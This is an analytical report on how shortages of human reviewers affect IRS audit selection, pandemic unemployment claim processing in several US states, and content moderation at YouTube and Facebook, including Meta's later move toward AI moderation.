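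The IRS's *4.1.1 Planning and Monitoring* (2006) listed the marginal yield of audits as one of six factors in allocating staff between offices. The corresponding list in the 2020 instructions omits it, though planners may still consider it elsewhere. Even in 2006, marginal yield helped decide where auditors should work, but the budget limited how many there were.

### Letter audits and low-income filers

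The IRS needs different kinds of auditors for different audits. A revenue agent may spend weeks going through a company's books, sometimes at its premises. In a letter audit, which the IRS calls a correspondence examination, a more junior employee asks the taxpayer to send documents about one or two items. Many letter audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is larger for those with children. These audits often check whether a child lived with the person claiming the credit.

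Computers do much of the selection for letter audits, using rules that compare a return with other records about the child's relationship to the taxpayer and where the child lives. Staff then plan how many audits to start "based on existing resources" and the supply of scored returns, according to the IRS's *4.1.26 Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025). Staff capacity therefore limits letter audits too, though each one takes much less staff time.

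Suppose an agency has enough revenue agents for 200 complex audits a year and enough junior staff for 2,000 letter audits. If half of the agents leave, it can do 100 complex audits and still send 2,000 letters. Complex audits halve, but the total number of audits, and therefore the audit rate, falls by less than 5%. People who can be audited by letter then make up a larger share of those audited.

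GAO's 2022 report also found that audit rates fell at every income level in the 2010s, and fell most for people with incomes of $200,000 or more. IRS officials explained that audits of these taxpayers are more complex and need more staff attention, while audits of low-income taxpayers are partly automated, so the agency could continue them with fewer people. The IRS still audited the richest taxpayers at higher rates than most, but it also audited people with the lowest incomes, especially those claiming the earned income tax credit, at above-average rates.

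The agency gave Congress a similar account in 2019. ProPublica's *IRS: Sorry, but It's Just Easier and Cheaper to Audit the Poor* (2019) reports that 39% of audits the previous year, about 380,000, were of people claiming the credit. The IRS commissioner defended these audits as an efficient use of available staff, and said that auditing more wealthy people would require Congress to fund more auditors and the IRS to hire and train them. This supports the capacity explanation, though an agency that wants a larger budget also has a reason to emphasize it.

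Letter audits help catch improper payments of the earned income tax credit. The government estimates that these payments made up between a quarter and a third of spending on the credit in recent years, often because the rules about children are complicated. The IRS can also hold back doubtful refunds. But a cheap audit may find an error easily and still recover much less money than a harder one would.

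The IRS's choice of whom to audit also affects Black taxpayers disproportionately. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency audited them at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit.

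In their simulations, choosing the returns with the most unreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Some other policies would have, such as trying to reduce the number of audits that find nothing, focusing on wrongly claimed credits, and limiting the number of complex returns. The limit on complex returns connects the disparity to staffing, because those returns need more skilled auditors. But the IRS could change what its selection rules look for without hiring anyone. GAO examined a pilot in which the IRS measured success by audit revenue, which reflects how much tax is missing as well as whether a return contains an error.

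The 2025 cuts have not yet shifted audits towards lower incomes as clearly as the earlier cuts did. The extra tax proposed after letter audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025. For field audits, where agents do more demanding work, it fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. But the number of audits fell for both income groups in the table. People with incomes above $400,000 accounted for 15% of the audits started in 2024 and 14% in 2025, still a higher share than in 2023.

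### Can the IRS do more with fewer auditors?

The Treasury reported that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, although the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its workforce since January 2025. This increase is weak evidence about audits, because collecting unpaid tax brought in 87% of enforcement revenue in fiscal 2025 and audits only 7%. If revenue from audits had fallen by half, an 18% rise in revenue from collections would still have produced an overall increase of about 12%.

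Computer-generated letters also helped collections. The IRS paused many of its automated notices during the pandemic and began restarting them in February 2024. In fiscal 2023 it sent no notices to individuals who had failed to file a return, and in fiscal 2025 it sent about 3.2 million, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*.

The IRS unit that collects debts by phone and letter brought in $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $12.7 billion, even though its year-end staff fell from 4,828 to 2,857. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) warned against treating this as a simple gain in productivity. Many of those who left had worked for part of the year, and the restarted notices brought in money that did not depend on them. Still, the figures suggest that the IRS can collect debts it already knows about with fewer people,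 at least for a time, though finding unreported income is a different task.

Existing models for selecting returns lead to a high share of audits that end with no change in tax, according to TIGTA (2025), and the IRS is developing AI models to choose returns and issues more accurately. Better selection could free auditors for more productive audits and spare honest taxpayers unnecessary ones.

The possible gain is limited, however. If the IRS does 30% fewer audits, each one must bring in 43% more on average to raise the same revenue. If 30% of audits currently found nothing, the agency would have to replace all of them with audits as productive as the rest to reach that average. Models that also find larger amounts of unpaid tax could raise the average further, but those cases tend to need the revenue agents who have left.

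GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also questions whether the IRS is ready to carry out its AI plans. The agency listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, but 77 were still in development. For more than a quarter of them, it had not recorded how they were supposed to help. Its research and analytics group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to work out which AI skills it lacks and how to get them.

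## Unemployment claims in the pandemic: fraud flags without enough adjudicators

When a state unemployment agency is short of reviewers, it often holds the claims it doubts, so people who have just lost their jobs go without income until someone reads their files. This differs from a shortage of auditors at the IRS, which leads it to accept more tax returns as filed and does not harm the taxpayers it skips. In 2020, US states received many times more unemployment claims than their staff could review. California first paid people without the usual checks, then at the end of the year stopped payments on more than a million claims, most of which turned out to be legitimate.

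### How a claim reaches an adjudicator

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal rules. To qualify, workers must have earned enough recently, have lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and be able and available to work.

In California most people apply online, and a computer compares the claim with government records. If everything matches, the computer files the claim automatically. Otherwise an employee has to review it. The mismatch can be as small as a middle initial on the claim where the driver's license has a full middle name, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022).

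Some questions always need a human adjudicator, such as whether the reason a worker quit or was fired rules out benefits. The Georgia State Auditor's *GDOL's Unemployment Insurance Pandemic Response* (2022) describes the process in Georgia. The Georgia Department of Labor (GDOL) sends the worker's last employer a questionnaire, due back within 10 days. An adjudicator reads the answers, may phone both sides, and issues a written decision. If the claimant is eligible, payment should follow within two days.

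The US Department of Labor sets targets for both stages. States should make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days of the first week for which the person is eligible, depending on whether the state has an unpaid waiting week. They should also decide 80% of eligibility issues within 21 days of discovering them. States that miss the targets face no penalty, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The department also expects states to keep improper payments to 10% or less, which encourages them to check more claims and makes the deadlines harder to meet.

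### More claims than any state could staff for

GAO's *Pandemic Programs Posed Challenges, and DOL Could Better Address Customer Service* (2022) compared new claims in six states from March to May 2020 with claims in the same months of 2019. Claims under the regular program were 10 to almost 25 times higher. A new federal program, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed people and others who could not normally claim. With those claims included, Michigan's total was 33 times higher.

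The federal government pays states to run unemployment insurance based partly on how many claims they handle. As unemployment fell after the 2007–2009 recession, this funding dropped from about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019. The formula left states with roughly as many reviewers as they needed in a good year. California's Employment Development Department (EDD, 2020) told the governor that it had staff for an unemployment rate of 3.9%. The rate reached 16.2% in April 2020. In Georgia, the division that handles benefits shrank from 285 employees in 2013 to 194 in 2019, according to 11Alive, an Atlanta television station.

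States borrowed employees from other agencies, hired contractors and authorized overtime. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but its new claims rose from 73,000 to more than 2 million, so each employee had roughly 14 times as many new claims as before. Minnesota officials used a federal staffing model to calculate that they would need about 4,000 people, which they considered impractical.

New adjudicators also need training. Arizona shortened its course, which had taken six to eight weeks, to five weeks. In California, learning to process claims took six months. Someone hired on the day of the state's stay-at-home order in March would have been ready in September, but EDD received nearly 2.4 million claims in April alone.

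### Ten times as many reviews as California could finish

In July 2020 California's governor appointed a team to find out why unemployment claims were stuck. Its leaders were Yolanda Richardson, a senior state official, and Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. Richardson and Pahlka (2020) reported in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that in one week of August the department (EDD) received about 60,400 online claims a day and sent 40% of them, or 24,100, to manual review. EDD staff had never finished more than 2,400 reviews in a day, so the daily load was about 10 times the most they had ever completed.

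An experienced employee could finish 24 claims a day, so keeping up with new claims would have taken about 1,000 experienced employees. EDD expanded its identity verification staff from 20 in January to 460 in August, and its claim filing staff from 546 to 933. But experienced employees had to stop processing claims to train the new hires, and some tasks took two to five times as long as in January. The team advised against letting new hires work overtime in their first three months, because it only made more work for their experienced colleagues.

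The team concluded that EDD should send fewer claims to review. Doubts about identity caused 78% of manual reviews, but in 183,167 identity cases from May to July, EDD judged only 804 people, or 0.44%, to be impostors. Claimants who appealed identity decisions in the first half of the year won 53% of the time. Impostors with a complete set of stolen details could pass the automated checks and never reach a reviewer.

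A rough calculation suggests that a check with a yield of 0.44% could still be worth making if reviewers were idle. California later found that it had paid an average of about $17,400 on each claim whose owner it could not identify. If a review prevents a loss of that size 0.44% of the time, it saves about $77 on average. A reviewer who handles 24 claims a day spends 20 minutes on each, which would cost $20 at $60 an hour. At a load of 10, however, each extra review also delayed honest people further down the queue, and that delay is a better argument for the team's advice than the low yield.

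EDD resisted the advice at first, arguing that the volume of claims pointed to more fraud and that this was the wrong time to relax its checks. Managers also believed that the tens of thousands of people who had not answered identity requests were fraudsters. Some probably were, but EDD could not know who had replied because it had piles of unopened mail.

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) then stopped accepting new claims for two weeks, until October 5, while it set up ID.me, an online identity service, according to YubaNet's *10,000 unemployment claims backlogged per day, claims paused for 2 weeks* (2020). The California State Auditor's *EDD's Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021) found that the service helped raise the share of online claims filed automatically from about 57% to more than 90%. This reduced the workload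 far more than hiring had. But in the first eight weeks, about 20% of apparently legitimate applicants, or nearly 144,000 people, could not prove their identity through ID.me. They had to apply by phone or on paper, which created more manual work.

### Paying first and checking later

In March 2020, the state official who oversees EDD told it to pay people without first deciding whether they were able and available to work. EDD went further and stopped making most eligibility decisions, including whether people who had quit had a good reason. The California State Auditor concluded that this almost certainly got money to many people sooner.

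By December, EDD had put off 12.7 million eligibility questions affecting up to 2.4 million people. It estimated that each took 30 minutes on average, so resolving half of them would take more than 3 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 people. An EDD manager said this overstated the number that needed significant work. People who had applied honestly risked having to repay money they had already spent.

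The relaxed checks also let fraud through. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) found that EDD paid $111 billion in benefits from March to December 2020, including $10.4 billion on claims it later suspected were fraudulent because it could not confirm the claimants' identities. EDD paid about $1 billion of this after managers removed a safeguard, wrongly believing other checks would stop the payments.

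Even when EDD's systems detected a problem, there were often too few people to act on it:

- Until late July, two employees had to stop payments by hand on a daily list of suspicious claims. On each of the six days the auditor sampled, the list had more than 1,000 entries.
- A comparison with employers' records produced 840,000 matches between March and November, four times as many as in all of 2019. Each suggested that someone was claiming while working, or that an impostor was using a worker's identity. Staff had completed 113,000 of these reviews by the end of November, and payments generally continued on the rest.

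GAO later estimated that unemployment fraud nationwide totaled $100 billion to $135 billion during the pandemic. California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported that 94% of the state's suspected fraud was in temporary federal programs, which lacked basic safeguards. Better staffing of the state's regular program would not have prevented most of it.

### Payments stopped on more than a million claims

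In September 2020, EDD made its first large attempt to stop the fraud by having Bank of America freeze 344,000 of the debit cards used to pay benefits. EDD had no plan for unfreezing the cards that belonged to honest claimants.

In December, EDD hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million of them, and EDD stopped the payments without warning. Claimants then had to prove their identity through ID.me or lose their accounts. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that 600,000 of the flagged claims, or 55%, were legitimate. Those claimants received nothing for the several weeks it took to restore their payments. In a statement published by the California State Auditor, EDD said 1.4 million claimants had been flagged as high risk. The figures may differ because EDD counted people rather than claims, or because its count covered a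 different period.

The other 500,000 claims were not all fraudulent. Some people had probably used up their benefits already and had no reason to answer, and others may have given up. At most 45% of the flagged claims were therefore fraudulent. That is high enough to justify a closer look at the claims, but it is a much weaker reason to stop every payment before reviewing them.

The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that EDD should have given claimants 30 days' notice before stopping payments. At the average regular benefit of $330 a week, another 30 days of payments on 500,000 fraudulent claims would have cost about $700 million. Stopping 600,000 legitimate claims for four weeks held back about $800 million. Those claimants could recover the money later, but they needed it at the time for rent and food. The choice depends on how heavily the state weighs a permanent loss of public money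 against a delay for people without wages.

During the pandemic, California also disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failure to provide information, nearly all over identity documents. At the time, each of its field offices held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% won. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all 3.4 million was probably lower.

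### How California counted its backlog

The size of the published backlog depended heavily on how it was defined. In late September 2020 it stood at more than 1.6 million claims, which the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID-19* (2020) divided into about 600,000 unprocessed applications and 1 million claims with interrupted payments.

On December 15 EDD reported a backlog of 685,700 claims. The California State Auditor asked it to recount only the claims that were unpaid because EDD had work to finish, and the number fell to 17,500. Another 345,700 were waiting for claimants to certify that they were still eligible. Most of the rest needed work unrelated to issuing a payment, such as checking whether EDD had paid too much.

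The larger number is more useful for planning staff, and the smaller one for finding people who were waiting on EDD. Neither fully measures the delay. Some people had not certified because they did not understand that they had to, and EDD's call centers could rarely help. The count of 17,500 also came shortly before EDD stopped payments on the 1.1 million flagged claims. In January 2021 EDD cut the time claimants had to certify from 120 days to 30, and more than 250,000 claims dropped out of the reported backlog without anyone reviewing them.

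### Why moving the threshold could not prevent both failures

California's two failures had opposite effects on claimants, but in both cases EDD had more checks to make than people to make them.

| | Checks relaxed | Checks tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From March 2020 | From September 2020 |
| EDD's decision | Pay before deciding eligibility, and waive an identity safeguard | Freeze 344,000 debit cards, then stop 1.1 million claims |
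| Work left for reviewers | 12.7 million eligibility questions and 727,000 employer matches | Identity problems on the frozen and stopped accounts |
| Result | $10.4 billion paid on suspect claims by December | 600,000 legitimate claims unpaid for several weeks |

An invented example shows why a threshold between the two would not have solved the problem. An agency receives 100,000 claims a week, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and its adjudicators can review 2,000 claims a week. It gives each claim a fraud score and holds every claim above the review threshold until someone has reviewed it. Of the 5,000 claims with the highest scores, 60% are fraudulent, spread evenly through the group. The fraud rate is 10% among the next 15,000 claims. The remaining 80,000 include the other 500 fraudulent claims.

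| Claims held each week | Fraudulent claims paid | Honest claims held | Weekly growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,800 | 800 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 15,500 | 18,000 |

If the agency holds 2,000 claims a week for review, the queue stays stable, but the agency pays most of the fraudulent claims. Holding 20,000 stops most of the fraud but adds nine weeks' work to the backlog every week. At 5,000, the agency still pays 2,000 fraudulent claims, and its backlog still grows. Changing the threshold can only trade losses of public money against delays for honest claimants.

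To reduce both, the agency has to change something else. It can add adjudicators, if it has months to train them, or use a faster identity test. If an online service immediately cleared 80% of the honest claimants in the bottom row, 7,600 claims would still need review by a person each week: 3,100 honest ones and 4,500 fraudulent ones. That is almost four times what the adjudicators can review, but the backlog would grow by 5,600 a week instead of 18,000.

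### Georgia's delays and their causes

Georgia had a similar surge but a more manual system. New claims rose from 17,000 in February 2020 to about 716,000 in April. During the 2007–2009 recession, they took 14 months to peak at 76,000. A specialist had to look at every claim filed by an individual, and an adjudicator had to decide the harder ones. In June 2021 the state had only about 65 adjudicators.

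Half of the people who became eligible between April and June 2020 and eventually received money got their first payment within 13 days, but the slowest 5% waited more than 94 days. Among people who became eligible between October and December, the slowest 5% waited more than 143 days, even though claim volume was far lower by then. In all, about 37,400 people waited more than 120 days.

Officials said most early claims came from layoffs, while later ones more often involved resignations and firings, which only an adjudicator can decide. That is consistent with a shortage of adjudicators, but some of the longest waits came from appeals that overturned a denial, and the Georgia State Auditor could not get the data to measure each cause. The agency blamed the volume of claims, new programs and limited funding, and denied that a lack of automation had contributed.

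Old computer systems explain some of the delay nationwide. States with modern systems launched two of the new federal programs 8 and 15 days earlier on average, according to GAO. But five of the six states GAO studied had modernized before the pandemic and still had trouble paying on time.

The new programs had a larger effect, at least in Georgia. Among people who became eligible between April and June 2020, the 5% with the longest waits waited more than 220 days under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, compared with 66 days under the regular program. Applicants first had to apply for regular benefits and be refused, so staff had to handle many of them twice.

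Identity theft increased both the workload and the losses. GAO's *Transformation Needed to Address Program Design, Infrastructure, and Integrity Risks* (2022) reports that estimated improper payments rose from $8.0 billion in fiscal 2020 to $78.1 billion in 2021, and that the Department of Labor named identity theft as a main cause. The shortage of reviewers allowed some fraudulent claims to keep being paid after a computer had flagged them, though it did not cause the fraud itself.

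The evidence that staffing caused delays is therefore strongest for claims that needed a person's judgment. At California's load of 10, many of these claims would almost certainly have waited even with newer computers. But no state could have kept ten times its usual staff in reserve, so the mistake states could more realistically have avoided was sending so many claims to people.

### Michigan's fraud system without reviewers

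In October 2013, several years before the pandemic, Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS that could issue unemployment fraud decisions without anyone reading the case. The state also cut about a third of the unemployment agency's staff. MiDAS looked for differences between claimants' reports and employers' records. It sent claimants questions, often to online accounts they no longer used, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

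Fully automated decisions continued until 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review found error rates of 85% for decisions made by the computer alone and 44% for those with some employee involvement. Even 44% is very high, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference may not be due to employee involvement.

Michigan settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had seized. Unlike California in 2020, Michigan was not facing a sudden surge when it gave up human review. Because the computer decided these cases, they never entered a queue, and a report on backlogs would not have revealed the problem.

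### Staffing and AI since the pandemic

Several years after the surge, some states still struggled with ordinary numbers of claims. The North Carolina State Auditor found that in 2023 the state made about $7.8 million of first payments late and had not adopted a plan for the next downturn. In Georgia, 74% of first payments were on time at the end of 2024, according to GBPI (2025), a policy research group. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Expected budget cuts may further slow Georgia's unemployment claim process* (2025) reports that the state was 12 percentage points below the 87% standard in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 9 points below in the second.

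California kept its stricter identity checks, and officials still disagree about them. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to reject tens of millions of dollars for fraud-prevention tools because they made it harder for legitimate claimants to get paid, according to the Associated Press' *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*. The director of the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) replied that people were underestimating how much identity theft there was.

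States have also begun to use AI and other automation for tasks surrounding adjudication. Georgia's system now identifies appeal requests and opens case files without staff, and the agency uses AI to help with calls and online inquiries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Labor Department seeks to modernize, rehabilitate image after COVID debacle*. This can free employees for other work, but a person still has to decide whether a claimant who quit had a good reason.

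In 2024, Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system that drafts appeal decisions from hearing transcripts. A human referee checks each draft before issuing it. If a hearing takes one hour and writing the decision takes three, a referee can finish two cases in an eight-hour day. If checking a draft takes half an hour, the same referee can finish five. But a long queue gives referees a reason to spend five minutes on a draft instead of thirty, and Michigan's 44% error rate suggests that mistakes can be common when people play only a small part in decisions. To tell whether the drafts are helping, the state would need to track both how quickly referees issue them and how often higher appeals reverse them.

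## Social media moderation: what happened when reviewers were sent home or cut

In March 2020, social media companies sent most of their reviewers home within days, while the rules on what people may post stayed almost the same. YouTube let software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first, and removals nearly doubled. Facebook, which relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, acted on far fewer of them. Six years later, Facebook's owner, Meta, began replacing reviewers with AI by choice, arguing that its newer models make fewer mistakes.

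### How Facebook decides which posts people see

In the spring of 2023 Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, according to company figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. A reviewer working 160 hours a month would have to read about seven posts a second to cover that share.

Reviewers therefore see only what users or software flag. Early in the pandemic, Scripps News cited a study that counted 3 million flagged Facebook posts a day and 15,000 moderators. That is 200 posts per moderator, or 2.4 minutes per post in an eight-hour day. If the number of flags was similar in 2023, the deferral rate was about 0.15%.

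Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how Facebook, where they all worked, handles these posts:

1. A user reports a post, or a model that estimates the chance of a violation flags it. Either event creates a review job.
2. The system puts the job in a queue with others of the same kind, such as suspected hate speech from one region.
3. It ranks the jobs in each queue and can reorder them as posts gain views.
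4. A reviewer with the right language and training takes the highest-ranked job. The reviewer then clears the post, removes it or passes it to someone else.

Software removes the clearest violations without review. For the rest, Facebook estimates a "review value", which is roughly the number of bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes. This value depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the violation would be and how long the review takes.

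*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three methods platforms use to rank posts for review. The first ranks posts by how likely they are to break the platform's rules, the second by that likelihood multiplied by recent views, and the third by that likelihood multiplied by the views still expected. Suppose one post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules and will get 100 more views, while another has a 20% chance and will get 10,000. The first method ranks the 90% post higher, but the third ranks the other higher because it should produce 2,000 views of prohibited material, compared with 90.

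Better ranking of posts for review can partly make up for missing staff. A simulation in a paper by four researchers, two of whom work at Meta, tested a rule that puts less weight on the small chance that a post will become hugely popular. In the simulation, this rule prevented as many harmful views as the existing rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

QUEST is a simulator that replays past jobs and reviewers' schedules so managers can test a change before making it. In one example, managers consider moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. Total reviewer hours stay at 1,660, but the share of that time spent on jobs rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a job's arrival to a decision rises from about 3 minutes to 22. That is a sevenfold increase, compared with the eight- or ninefold increase predicted by the formula given earlier for a queue with one reviewer.

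Makhijani and colleagues also write that queueing theory usually assumes there are enough staff for the arriving work, and that Facebook does not meet this assumption. In an overloaded queue, the ranking acts like a threshold set by reviewer capacity, because posts near the bottom may wait until nobody is viewing them any more. Facebook also uses the simulator to set score thresholds, because the best use of its reviewers depends on those thresholds.

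### YouTube removed more videos

When the offices closed, WYSU (2020) reported that some moderation could not be done from home for privacy and security reasons. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube said they would rely more on automation, and Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* quotes their warnings about mistakes.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the decision unusually openly. Normally, software flags a video and a person checks it. With few reviewers, YouTube could have used a capacity-bound threshold, flagging only as many videos as they could handle. It expected this to keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos online, so it instead let the software remove videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless.

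YouTube's video removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. The table combines figures from MyJoyOnline (2020), Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) and Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice as Many Videos After Switch to AI Moderation*. The last column covers one later quarter and uses figures from Google's *Transparency Report*, published by March 2025.

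| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 160,000 | 72,301 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The 25% was not unusually low for the period. YouTube had reinstated 22% of 109,000 appealed videos in an earlier quarter, according to Tubefilter's *community guidelines enforcement report*.

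The number of wrong removals among the 11.4 million is hard to estimate. The 160,000 reinstatements are close to a minimum. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be 5.7 million, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, which would make that figure too high. But three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and many of their owners may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble.

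YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter, its reviewers allow millions of videos flagged by its software to stay up. With most reviewers absent, many such videos would have come down, so they could make up a large part of the 5.4 million extra removals.

The extra removals were concentrated in child safety and violent extremism, where YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy and removals more than tripled. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at 33.5%. Some of the videos removed for this reason were innocent dares and challenges that the software misclassified as dangerous.

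YouTube softened the effect on creators by mostly not issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without review, and by assigning extra staff to appeals. Some of the checking that used to happen before a removal now happened afterwards, and only for creators who appealed. In September 2020 its product chief said human moderators were coming back.

### Facebook missed more where it depended on people

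Facebook relied on people to judge posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. In March it moved this work from contractors to full-time employees and added staff, according to WYSU. Even so, the number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on fell by almost half in the second quarter.

Except for the first two numbers for suicide and self-injury, which come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, the figures below come from three reports by Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity: *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021).

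| Posts acted on in 2020 | Jan–March | April–June | July–Sept | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million | 6.6 million |

Instagram, which Facebook owns, acted on 277,400 suicide and self-injury posts in the second quarter, 1.3 million in the third and 3.4 million in the fourth. Rosen attributes the fourth-quarter increases on both platforms to greater reviewer capacity, although the company was still rebuilding its workforce in February 2021. The number of posts Instagram acted on for child nudity and sexual exploitation also fell by about half in the second quarter, to 481,000, and returned to 1 million in the third.

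In these categories, losing a reviewer can leave up more posts than that person would have reviewed, because reviewers' decisions also help train the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. If each confirmed post leads to the removal of 20 copies, one missed review leaves the post and its 20 copies online.

Facebook's software found most hate speech, and removals of it rose while reviewers were away. Rosen attributes the rise to wider use of automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese, and to better detection in English. But more removals do not necessarily mean better decisions. Scripps News reports that a system tuned to catch pandemic profiteers took down posts by volunteers sewing masks for first responders.

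Facebook also lost much of its ability to find such mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, though it let people register their disagreement and reviewed many of those cases. According to the digital rights group EFF, Instagram users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter, and the company restored 690 posts. In the second quarter, it recorded no appeals and restored 70 of the more than 380,000 posts it removed.

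On Facebook, the company removed 533,000 posts as terrorist content and later restored them without any appeal from users. These were 6% of its removals in the category, up from 3% in the first quarter. A platform can evidently find many of its own errors when it looks for them, so Instagram's tiny number of restored posts doesn't show that its software was accurate.

The shortage also interrupted the measurement of missed posts. Facebook estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to prohibited content, by having people label a sample of what users see. Like a below-threshold test, this can find missed posts, because the sample includes posts that nobody flagged. In the second quarter Facebook could not calculate prevalence for nudity or violent content because it had assigned its reviewers to removing harmful posts instead. Facebook said openly that it had paused the measurement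 and resumed it within months, whereas U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests to avoid finding more work.

### What else changed in 2020

The loss of reviewers in spring 2020 comes closer to an experiment than anything in the banking or tax cases, because companies sent them home for reasons unrelated to the posts. But the posts also changed, as people spent far more time online and false claims about the virus spread. The shortage was also uneven. Companies gave some regions priority for the remaining reviewers, according to Brookings' *COVID 19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, and automated tools worked less well in less widely spoken languages.

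YouTube lost reviewers at the same time as it decided to remove more videos. Both contributed to the doubling of its reinstatement rate, and the published figures don't separate their effects. YouTube could have lost the same reviewers but kept the rate near 25% by removing fewer videos.

Other factors affected Facebook's figures. The company broadened its hate speech rules during 2020, so some of the increase in removals came from kinds of posts it had previously allowed. In a press call published as Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), executives gave two reasons for a late drop in action on child exploitation. A technical fault had let some content through from mid-November, and viral material had made the previous quarter's figure unusually high.

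The number of suicide and self-injury posts Facebook acted on began to fall before reviewers went home in March 2020. It dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. At the earlier rate, Facebook would have acted on 3.3 million in January and February alone. Something else must have caused most of the first drop, so only the later fall to 911,000 can be attributed to the reviewers' absence.

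I still find the Facebook evidence convincing for suicide and self-injury. The numbers fell further when reviewers left and rose as they returned, on both platforms, and the company named reviewer capacity as the cause. Hate speech removals, which depended more on software, changed differently over the same months. A general change in how much people posted would not easily explain both patterns.

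### Meta's higher threshold in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to require more confidence before its software removed a post. It also limited its active searches to violations of its most serious rules, such as those on terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations, it would mostly wait for a user to report the post.

Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter.

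Meta's stated reason was to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, not to save reviewers' time. That reason would justify a higher threshold no matter how many reviewers a company has. But posts in the uncertain range would then be good candidates for human review, and Meta chose to leave most of them up. The change probably also reduced reviewers' workload, though Meta has not published figures showing by how much.

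Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes. Such mistakes fall almost automatically when a platform removes less. Suppose software has been removing 10,000 posts that each have an 85% chance of breaking the rules. Leaving them up avoids about 1,500 wrongful removals but also leaves about 8,500 prohibited posts online. If the company counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, its figures will show the improvement and omit the prohibited posts.

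Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a more useful measure, and Meta began publishing it later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Out of 100 billion posts, that could mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals.

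### Replacing reviewers with AI in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators and more on new systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those companies.

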